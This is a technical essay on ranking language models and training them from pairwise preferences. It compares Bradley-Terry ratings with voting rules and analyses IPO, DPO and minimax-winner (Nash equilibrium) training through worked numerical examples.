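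Near-copies can also change which model ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A leads. If a copy of C is added, A's average is still 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because B has another easy opponent, and B takes first place. The order changes even though preferences are the same and contain no cycle.

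It is hard to tell from outside whether this happens on Arena, but similar models are common there. Three of the top ten in November 2026 were versions of Gemini 4, and six were Claude models. If Bradley-Terry were true, adding copies of a model would not systematically change the gaps between ratings.

### Voting rules and game-theoretic ratings

Lanctot and colleagues propose replacing Elo with methods from the theory of voting. They treat each task or comparison as a voter and each model as a candidate. They consider many rules, including these:

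- *Copeland's method* counts how many opponents a model beats by majority, with half a point for a tie.
- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- *Iterative maximal lotteries* finds a random mix of models that no other model beats more than half the time. The models in the mix share first place. The method then removes them and repeats the process for the next place.

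Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* in 2018. It starts from a similar mix but rates every model by its results against that mix. The table shows these methods applied to the example above, then to the same example with a copy of C added. The last column omits the copy but has C beat A 55% of the time, which creates a cycle.

| Method | Original example | With a copy of C | With a cycle |
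|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Copeland | A, B, C | A, B, C | All tied |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Iterative maximal lotteries | A, B, C | A, B, C | All tied |
| Nash averaging | A, then B and C tied | A, then B and C tied | All tied |

All the alternatives keep A in first place when somebody copies C, but each has a drawback. Copeland's method treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, and copies can still affect it when there is a cycle. If we add a copy of C to the last column's example, B beats two opponents and moves from a tie into sole first place. Ranked pairs resists copies, but it has to overrule a majority when there is a cycle. In the last column, it puts A first and C last, although most people prefer C to A.

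Iterative maximal lotteries overrules nobody, but it may not name a single best model. In the last column it mixes A, B and C in proportions of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, which may be accurate but is little use to someone who wants to choose one model. Nash averaging ignores results against models outside the mix, so in the first column it ties B and C even though B beats C three times out of four. Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging, when applied to tasks, can judge models on just a few tasks and discard the rest.

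Two things that people might want from a leaderboard also conflict. A model that beats every other by majority should come first, and a model that comes first on both coding prompts and writing prompts should come first on the combined prompts. Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule without randomness can guarantee both. Ranking by average position guarantees only the second, while ranked pairs and Copeland's method guarantee only the first. Maximal lotteries guarantee both because they can return a random mix of models.

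Game Arena's results show that the choice of ranking rule can change which model comes first even without a cycle. Eight models played all three games, and we can treat each game as a voter. Gemini 3 Pro finished ahead of each of the other seven in at least two games, so any majority rule puts it first. But it came sixth in poker, and GPT-5.2 has a better average position because it came third, first and third. The majorities among all eight models form a strict order, so intransitivity does not cause this disagreement.

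For Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a more elaborate game-theoretic rating, because a model's results depend on the role it gets. They imagine a game in which one player picks a role and two others each pick a model. Each model-picker wants the higher win rate in that role, and the role-picker wants the largest gap between the two. A model's rating is its average advantage over the models chosen, in the roles chosen, when all three players play well. This gives most weight to the roles that best separate the models, so the rating no longer describes how a model would do in an ordinary game, where half the players are plain villagers.

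### Are there cycles among the models on Arena?

Cycles among models can occur even if every response has a true score, as the dice example showed. Models also differ in what they are good at. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those asking for film recommendations. Variation like this could produce a cycle, although GPT-4 was ahead on every topic they tested.

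The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published for 12 models contain cycles. Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 51% of the time, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time. Gemini Pro forms another cycle with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. But both cycles depend on GPT-3.5's narrow majority over Claude 2.1, which comes from only 351 votes. Two evenly matched models would usually produce a result at least that uneven.

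Arena has far more votes now, but it also has far more models. Its 427 models make 90,951 pairs, so the average pair has about 100 votes. Detecting a true majority of 55% would take nearly 800. According to their ratings, the leader should beat the model in tenth place only 54% of the time. If the top ten models were equally good, about 30 of their 120 triples would form cycles by chance, so finding some cycles in the raw votes would not show that preferences are intransitive.

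This lack of data is also a reason to keep Bradley-Terry. Majority rules need a result for every pair, and a few votes can reverse a narrow majority, while a Bradley-Terry fit can also use each model's results against its other opponents. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, ratings that can represent cycles did no better than Elo, which suggests that Bradley-Terry loses little accuracy by not representing them.

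There is little evidence so far that cycles distort the main leaderboards. The more practical criticism is that a model's rating depends on which opponents it is compared with. This is clear in AlpacaEval and could affect Arena whenever companies add similar models or Arena retires old ones. Arena could check this without changing its method by removing near-identical models from the data, refitting the ratings and publishing any changes in the ranking.

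## What did Azar et al. object to, and what does their method optimise?

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies two assumptions in reward-based training, both of which are approximations. The first is that one score per response can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected responses will also be accurate on the new responses the policy writes during training. DPO has no separate reward model, so it relies only on the first. Azar and colleagues propose an objective that avoids both assumptions.

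Azar et al. are mainly concerned with preferences close to 100%, which Bradley-Terry can fit only with enormous gaps between scores. This problem can arise even when preferences are perfectly transitive. Cycles play little part in their paper, and they never argue that human preferences are cyclic, but later work often credits their method with handling cycles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, says that the method "allows modeling non-transitive preferences".

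### One objective for several methods

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective called ΨPO, or Ψ-preference optimisation. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response from the policy, and y′ is the response it is compared with, drawn from μ, the fixed distribution that produced the training data. Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much a given win rate counts towards the objective.

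Because μ is fixed, averaging over opponents gives each response a single number, g(y). This number acts as a reward, so the solution has the same form as in ordinary reward-based training:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley-Terry holds with rewards r. Then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. ΨPO therefore gives the same policy as reward-based training and as DPO, whose loss is the Bradley-Terry fit with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy.

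Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and reward-based training give the same result even when Bradley-Terry is false, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. The log-odds version of ΨPO can then differ from both, because it averages log-odds, which can rank responses differently from a Bradley-Terry fit, as shown in the earlier discussion of cyclic parts.

### Why certainty defeats the KL penalty

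Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 100%. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The gap remains infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however strong the penalty.

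The DPO loss has the same problem. For each labelled pair it is −ln σ(β × h), where

h = ln(π(winner)/π(loser)) − ln(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser))

measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner. If the same response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum. Changing β alters how quickly the loss falls, but not where it leads.

Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though few real preferences are. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt. With such data, DPO's optimal policy doesn't depend on the reference policy.

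According to Azar and colleagues, reward-based training overfits less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO loses this protection. Developers stop DPO long before h becomes infinite, though, and Hu and colleagues note that stopping early can keep the policy closer to the reference. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's results worsened sharply as they reduced the penalty weight β, so β does matter in real training. The overfitting argument describes where DPO would end up if training continued indefinitely, and the damage in a normal training run may be much smaller.

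### Deriving IPO

To keep the penalty effective, Azar and colleagues choose the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, and call the resulting method *identity preference optimisation*, or IPO. The reward g(y) is then y's average win rate against μ, written w(y). *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) explains that IPO is reward-based training with this reward. Because the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty never becomes negligible beside it.

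Developers could estimate w(y) with a network and then use reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs neither:

1. Let a(y) = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). Taking logarithms of the solution shows that the best policy satisfies h(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)]/β for every pair.
2. One could therefore minimise the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation, with y and y′ drawn independently from μ. If μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses, the minimum is unique. But nobody knows w.
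3. Replace w(y) − w(y′) with the label I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. This looks wrong, because one label says nothing about how either response does against others. However, when we expand the square, the policy interacts with this term only through its product with h. The average of h × I is the average of a(y) × (2w(y) − 1), and the average of h × [w(y) − w(y′)] is exactly the same, because the average of w over μ is one half.
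4. Count each labelled pair in both orders, with I = 1 for the winner and I = 0 for the loser. The two squares, (h − 1/β)² and h², add up to 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

IPO therefore minimises

average of [h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β)]².

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a target value of h and penalises the policy for overshooting it. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, at which the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 148 times what it is under the reference policy. Labels that disagree push h in opposite directions, so when 70% of judges prefer one of two responses, h settles at 40% of the target.

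### Two responses

Suppose there are two responses, A always beats B, and the reference policy and μ both produce each of them half the time. A's average win rate is 75%, counting a meeting with itself as half a win, and B's is 25%. IPO then writes A with probability σ(0.5/β):

| Penalty weight β | DPO writes A | IPO writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

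This shows that β controls IPO, but not that writing A 62% of the time is better than always writing it. If everybody really prefers A, a policy that always writes A will please everybody. IPO's lower probability helps when the unanimous preference comes from a few labels.

The same β also has a different effect in each method. If 80% of judges prefer A and β is 1, DPO's best policy produces A 80% of the time, while IPO's produces it 57% of the time. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning β separately for each method.

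### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on *bandit* problems, which have no prompts and only a few possible responses. In the main tests, the policy consisted of three numbers, one per response. They trained it ten times, for 18,000 steps each time.

In one dataset of three comparisons, response A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. For every β Azar et al. tried, the policy trained with DPO ended up always producing A, while the policy trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, IPO's exact solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

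Three comparisons can also form a cycle, a case Azar and colleagues mention but don't test. Testing it would not have distinguished DPO from IPO, because each response would have one win and one loss, and both methods would leave the reference policy unchanged.

In another test, one response, C, never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO cut C's probability to zero for every β, while IPO reduced it more gradually as the penalty weakened. This matters because many responses in a large set will appear only once and lose. However, the dataset printed in the paper has A and B beating each other once and doesn't include C. Neither the DPO nor the IPO loss would change C's probability on that data, so the printed dataset can't be the one behind the result.

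The last test does include a cycle. A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 75%, while a fourth response, D, beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, with β = 0.1, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A. They attribute DPO's result to A's 99% win rate over B, but these win rates don't support that explanation. If every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 69% for D and 50% for A. DPO's best policy should then favour D too, unless the comparisons were uneven or too few to reflect the true rates.

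### IPO and DPO favour the same responses

As in the four-response test, DPO and IPO boost responses over the reference policy in the same order, and differ only in how much, whenever judges compare independent draws from μ and the fitted scores are finite. Both give the largest boost to the response with the highest average win rate against μ. DPO does so because a Bradley-Terry fit matches average win rates, and IPO does so by design.

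So IPO ranks responses by their Borda score, as Bradley-Terry fits do, and can likewise rank another response above the Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, the Condorcet winner A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If the three are equally common in the data, a policy trained using IPO with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 produces B 71% of the time and A only 26%.

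Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under a uniform reference policy, no fixed μ guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets the highest probability. For any particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ puts it first, but choosing that μ requires already knowing something about the preferences. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, IPO gets the order right for every μ.

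### What IPO does with a cycle

IPO can accept cyclic data because every response has an average win rate whether or not the preferences are transitive. But that average is still one number per response, so it can't represent the cycle. Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives:

| Share of A, B and C in the data | IPO writes A | IPO writes B | IPO writes C |
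|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Any of the three responses can come first, even though the preferences are the same in every row. IPO finds a policy that does well against the responses that are common in the data, but another policy may beat it. For example, a policy that always writes B beats the policy in the top row 58% of the time.

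Collecting new data and training again doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues study a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, starting from a uniform reference policy. They prove that repeated IPO keeps oscillating if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

Here λ is the share of new data that comes from the current policy, and α measures how closely the reference policy follows the current policy. With a 70% cycle, a fixed reference policy and only new data, the policy oscillates if β is below about 0.115. If the reference policy is fully replaced each round, any use of new data keeps the policy from settling.

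Chen and colleagues also saw oscillations in simulations based on human ratings of AI responses. For each pair of responses, they picked a random criterion, such as one of several quality ratings, and used the difference in ratings to set the win rate. This can create a cycle even when each criterion orders the responses consistently, so the simulations show what repeated IPO does with cycles but don't show that the raters had cyclic preferences. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops an online form of IPO that is more closely connected to equilibrium.

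### Responses missing from the data

IPO's guarantee depends on the data covering every response the reference policy can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, A, B and C, where judges compare only A and B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B, so any policy with the right ratio minimises it, including one that produces C 99% of the time.

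*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost always leave the solution underdetermined in this way, so the KL penalty can fail in IPO too. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that with poor coverage, a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still perform arbitrarily badly. Both papers describe solutions that the loss permits, but training starts from the reference policy, which makes the worst of them less likely in practice.

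A fixed target can also be too small to make the winner more likely than the loser. If the reference policy generates the loser 400 times as often as the winner, meeting the target exactly with β = 0.1 still leaves the loser 2.7 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reverse all such cases only if its target exceeds the reference policy's strongest bias towards a loser.

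### How IPO has performed since

Azar and colleagues didn't train any language models. Several later studies did, and they disagree about whether IPO beats DPO:

| Test | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| School maths, 7 billion parameters | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| Summaries, win rate over the starting model | 66–69% | 62–69% |
| Helpful and harmless chat, win rate over the starting model | 48–51% | 67–69% |

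The maths results come from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026). Li trained models with the same code and data and changed only the loss. In the main test of variants, with five runs each at 1.5 billion parameters, neither IPO nor any of the other 18 alternatives was significantly better than DPO. In a separate set of three runs, IPO scored 3.2 points higher than DPO, but DPO led in the larger model. Li used β = 0.1 for both methods, so tuning each separately might change the gap. School maths problems have correct answers, which makes them a poor test of methods for conflicting preferences.

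*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) ran the summary and chat tests on a 2-billion-parameter model and tuned each method. The ranges in the table cover two AI judges. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, so the summary difference could be chance, but the chat difference is too large for that. The paper's version of DPO collected new comparisons during training, which may have given it an advantage.

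Other results are just as mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that IPO scored lower than DPO on one benchmark (27.8 to 32.0) and higher on two others (53.0 to 45.5 and 8.83 to 8.56). Dutulescu and colleagues tested IPO and other existing methods on 11 benchmarks, and the best of them averaged only about 0.3 points more than DPO. Hu and colleagues found that their own method, EXPO, beat both IPO and DPO on chat and film reviews.

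*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends IPO to maximise one kind of preference while limiting another, such as a preference for harmful content. It proves guarantees without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

None of these comparisons isolates cyclic preferences, so they don't show whether IPO handles cycles better than DPO. The theory gives little reason to expect it to, since both methods favour responses with high average win rates against the same data.

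## What should training aim for when no response beats all the others?

Reward-based training and IPO both favour responses that do well on average against a fixed set of opponents. If a majority prefers one response in each comparison with another, developers could aim for that response instead. When the best responses form a cycle, no such response exists, so anyone who wants training to follow majorities needs another goal.

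### Four goals on one cycle

In the earlier cycle, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. Four goals give four different answers:

| Goal | Definition | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Beats every other response | None exists |
| Copeland winner | Beats the most responses | A, B and C tie with one win each |
| Highest Borda score | Has the best average win rate | C |
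| Minimax winner | No policy beats it more than half the time | A 25%, B 50%, C 25% |

A policy that always writes C loses 70% of the time to one that always writes B. The minimax winner ties with A, B and C, and therefore with every mixture of them.

In a cycle of three, each response's share of the minimax winner is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's margin over A is twice each of the other margins, so B gets twice the share of A or C. B wins only half its comparisons on average, but it gets the largest share because it is the only response that beats C, and C beats A by the largest margin.

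Swamy and colleagues define the Copeland winner as the option with the largest sum of preference scores, which can be confusing. When the scores are win rates, that option is the one with the highest Borda score, and it can differ from the Copeland winner as usually defined.

### Why an unbeaten policy always exists

Germain Kreweras proposed this goal in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues named it the *von Neumann winner* in 2015, when they studied it for algorithms that learn by comparing two options at a time.

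Suppose two players each pick a policy to maximize their win rate, which is the chance that a judge prefers their response. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the second player can hold the first to v, and so guarantee a win rate of 1 − v. Both players choose from the same policies, so they can guarantee the same win rate. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half. A policy that guarantees a win rate of one half is a minimax winner.

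A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Swamy and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. If (p, q) is an equilibrium, swapping the players shows that (q, p) is one too. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, combining the players' policies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium, so (p, p) is also an equilibrium. This is why a single language model can play both sides during training.

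The argument requires that developers can mix policies. In the dice example, each of the three policies loses to one of the others 5/9 of the time, so a developer who had to pick a single policy would always pick one that another policy beats.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax winner is the policy that always outputs it. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the Condorcet winner is also the response with the highest score, so reward-based training and equilibrium training have the same goal when there is no KL penalty.

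### A small change in the population

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, the population's preferences form a cycle in which every majority is two thirds.

Now suppose type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each. Then y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 2/3 + ε/4. This gives:

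| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share of the minimax winner |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 + 3ε/8 | 1/3 + ε/2 |
| y₂ | 1/2 − 3ε/8 | 1/3 + ε/2 |
| y₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 − ε |

A reward model gives y₁ the highest score if ε is slightly above zero, and y₂ if it is slightly below. A tiny change in the population can therefore completely switch the output of a policy that always writes the top response, but it hardly changes the shares in the minimax winner's mixture. Munos and colleagues argue that this nearly even mixture also reflects the population's diversity better.

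The switch is this abrupt only when the KL penalty is very weak. With ε = 0.01, the Bradley-Terry scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by about 0.02. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, a model trained on reward produces y₁ 37% of the time and y₂ 30%, which is also close to even.

The minimax winner isn't always stable either. With only two responses, it switches from always writing A to always writing B when A's support drops from 51% to 49%. Its smooth change in the example depends on the preferences forming a cycle.

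### A mixture that reward-based training can't reach

Swamy and colleagues prove that reward-based training and DPO can miss the minimax winner even with a KL penalty. In their example, A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner gives A and B a probability of 5/12 each and C a probability of 1/6. The reference policy is uniform, so it doesn't rule out any response.

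The paper's proof for reward-based training simplifies the rewards to 1 for B and 0 for both A and C. The policy must then write A and C equally often, which the minimax winner doesn't do. An actual Bradley-Terry fit gives C a higher reward than A, but the trained policy still doesn't match the minimax winner. The average win rates are 65% for B, 50% for C and 35% for A, so for any β the policy writes B most often, then C, then A. With β = 1, it writes B 48% of the time, C 31% and A 21%.

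For DPO, they show that the minimax winner always has a higher loss than the untrained reference policy. Each policy writes A and B equally often, so their losses on that pair are the same. The minimax winner writes A and B each 2.5 times as often as C. This lowers its loss on B and C, because B beats C, but raises its loss on A and C, because C always beats A. The increase is larger than the decrease for every value of β.

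The theorem concerns one round of training on a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues note that reward-based methods might approach the minimax winner on average if developers kept collecting new comparisons and updating the rewards.

### When does the minimax winner mix responses?

Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always writes the same response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Without one, every response loses to some other response, so no single response can be an equilibrium. A mixture of two responses can't be one either, because always writing the preferred response of the two beats the mixture. The equilibrium policy must therefore mix at least three responses.

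All of these responses come from the top tier, the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it. But the policy may leave out some responses in that tier. In one of the paper's examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy produces three of them with probability one third each and never produces the fourth.

In the random-ranking model of Liu and colleagues, Condorcet winners become rare as a fixed panel ranks more responses. The chance of a winner still falls to zero if some labellers have arbitrary rankings, as long as somewhat more than half of the panel follows the model.

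One paper concludes that equilibrium training is likely to preserve minority preferences. That doesn't hold for the whole population in the paper's model, because whenever one response has a larger weight than any other, the population has a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others. Equilibrium training without a KL penalty then always produces that winner, even when 49% of people prefer something else.

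In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of training on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and each dataset had 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. In one population, 40% ranked the colours red-green-blue and 60% blue-red-green. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red has the best average win rate. Reward-based training almost always produced red, and Swamy and colleagues' self-play method almost always produced blue.

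When the simulated preferences formed an even cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. Reward-based training settled on green, although no colour had an advantage. The experiment confirms that a small language model can learn these goals with three possible answers and plenty of comparisons. It doesn't show that such cycles occur in human preferences, or that people would like the resulting model better.

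### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, each player pays for moving away from the reference policy. The first player chooses π to maximise, and the second chooses π′ to minimise,

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Against a fixed opponent, this is reward-based training with a response's win rate against that opponent as its reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

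π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z.

The new policy appears on both sides of the equation. In IPO's solution, by contrast, the opponent is the distribution that produced the data. For the 70%, 70% and 90% cycle and a uniform reference policy, the solutions are:

| Penalty weight β | Reward-based training: A, B, C | Equilibrium: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 33%, 43% | 31%, 34%, 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.4%, 6%, 93% | 22%, 44%, 34% |
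| 0.01 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 24%, 50%, 26% |

A strong penalty keeps both players close to the reference policy, so the equilibrium is close to the policy IPO would produce with the reference policy as the opponent. This is why C leads when β is 1.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. With β = 0.1, a policy that always writes B beats the equilibrium policy 52.5% of the time. However, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that the penalised equilibrium is also the solution of a game in which neither player may move further from the reference policy than the equilibrium does, so no policy within that distance can beat it.

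The penalty makes the two kinds of training differ even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and judges prefer A 70% of the time. The reward gap is 0.85, but A's win rate against any policy is only 0.2 higher than B's. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, reward-based training results in a policy that produces A 99.98% of the time, while the equilibrium policy produces it 88% of the time.

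The difference disappears if the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's reward doesn't depend on what the first player writes, so it doesn't affect the best policy. Each player then maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out this connection in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* and propose using the log-odds game to generalise reward-based training to preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry.

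In a cycle, however, the log-odds game has a different equilibrium. For the 70%, 70% and 90% cycle without a penalty, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C 22%, 56% and 22% of the time. That policy loses to A 52.6% of the time, so it isn't a minimax winner. Log-odds also become infinite when judges are unanimous, the problem IPO was designed to avoid.

### How accurate do the preferences need to be?

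Shi and colleagues ask more generally which payoffs lead to good choices. They let the payoff be any function Ψ of the win probability and leave out the KL penalty. The equilibrium is always the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

If Ψ is continuous at ½, the equilibrium always stays within the top tier if and only if Ψ also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). This extra condition makes the game equivalent to a symmetric one, in which both players are in the same position.

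These results also apply to errors in a learned preference model. If the model gets every majority right, and its probabilities that each response in a pair beats the other add up to one, the equilibrium stays in the top tier even if the probabilities are wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee that the probabilities add up to one.

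Getting every majority right is difficult when some are narrow. Small errors can greatly change what the policy writes without changing its win rate much. In an earlier example, D beats A 53% of the time, B 52% and C 51%, while A, B and C form a cycle. If a preference model mistakenly estimates that D beats C only 49% of the time, D's share of the minimax winner falls from 100% to 25%. Yet always writing D would beat the resulting policy only 51% of the time.

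### Does answering at random help anyone?

The three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If a policy always writes A, one group always gets its favourite, another its second choice and the other its last. If the policy writes each response a third of the time, every group gets its first, second and last choices equally often. The average rank people receive is the same in both cases.

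Randomness therefore doesn't make people better off on average here. Swamy and colleagues defend it on the grounds that no large group is consistently unhappy. Randomness also prevents a majority from wanting to replace the policy. Two thirds of people would prefer a policy that always writes C to one that always writes A, but no alternative would get more than half the votes against the even mixture. The drawback is that someone who asks the same question twice may get conflicting answers.

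Another possible aim is for the model to write each response in proportion to its support. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff that can be learned from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching such a target, even under Bradley-Terry. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, the minimax winner writes A every time. Their game has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, both reward-based training and the log-odds game would produce a policy that writes A 70% of the time. But this isn't practical, because a uniform reference policy over all possible texts would produce gibberish.

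The strongest formal argument for the mixture comes from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule that satisfies versions of these conditions. They also note that adding a copy of one option to a maximal lottery need not change the other options' shares. If someone adds a copy of C to the 70%, 70% and 90% cycle, C and its copy can split C's 25%, and A and B keep their shares.

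One of Arrow's conditions is that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third, and maximal lotteries meet it only in a probabilistic form. Removing C from the cycle changes the minimax winner from a mixture that favours B to a policy that always writes A. A minimax winner is sure to remain one only if the removed response is one it never writes. The colour experiment tested only this easier case, because it removed green in the population with a blue majority, where green was never going to be chosen.

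Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that none of this helps if the comparisons don't reveal what people want. Someone may prefer one response in a comedy show and another at work, and society's preferences change over time.

### Do win rates ignore how much people care?

A win rate counts a mild preference as much as a strong one if each person chooses consistently. In the earlier college-admissions example, the minimax winner leaves out the information that greatly helps a minority, just as reward-based training does.

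Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce users' average benefit. They assume that each user gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))). A larger k means choices follow utilities more reliably. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

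Their bounds use the quantity

D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. With unlimited data, they prove:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium training | D(k) | D(k) |
| Reward-based training and DPO | Above D(k), at most D(k)² | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D(k) | At least D(k) |

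The proof for equilibrium training is short. Small differences in utility have a disproportionate effect on choices, because the curve σ is steepest in the middle. Drawing straight lines above and below the curve shows that, for any two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ (k/4) × U(π) − (σ(k) − ½) × U(π′),

where U is average utility. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the right-hand side can't be negative. Rearranging gives U(π′)/U(π) ≤ (k/4) / (σ(k) − ½), which is D(k).

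No method can do better in the worst case, because very different utilities can produce identical comparisons. Suppose k = 5 and 19.9% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. Users then split 50-50 on every pair, although A's average utility is 0.199 and that of each other response is 0.080. With one comparison per user, the data can't distinguish A from the others. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss A and end up with an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

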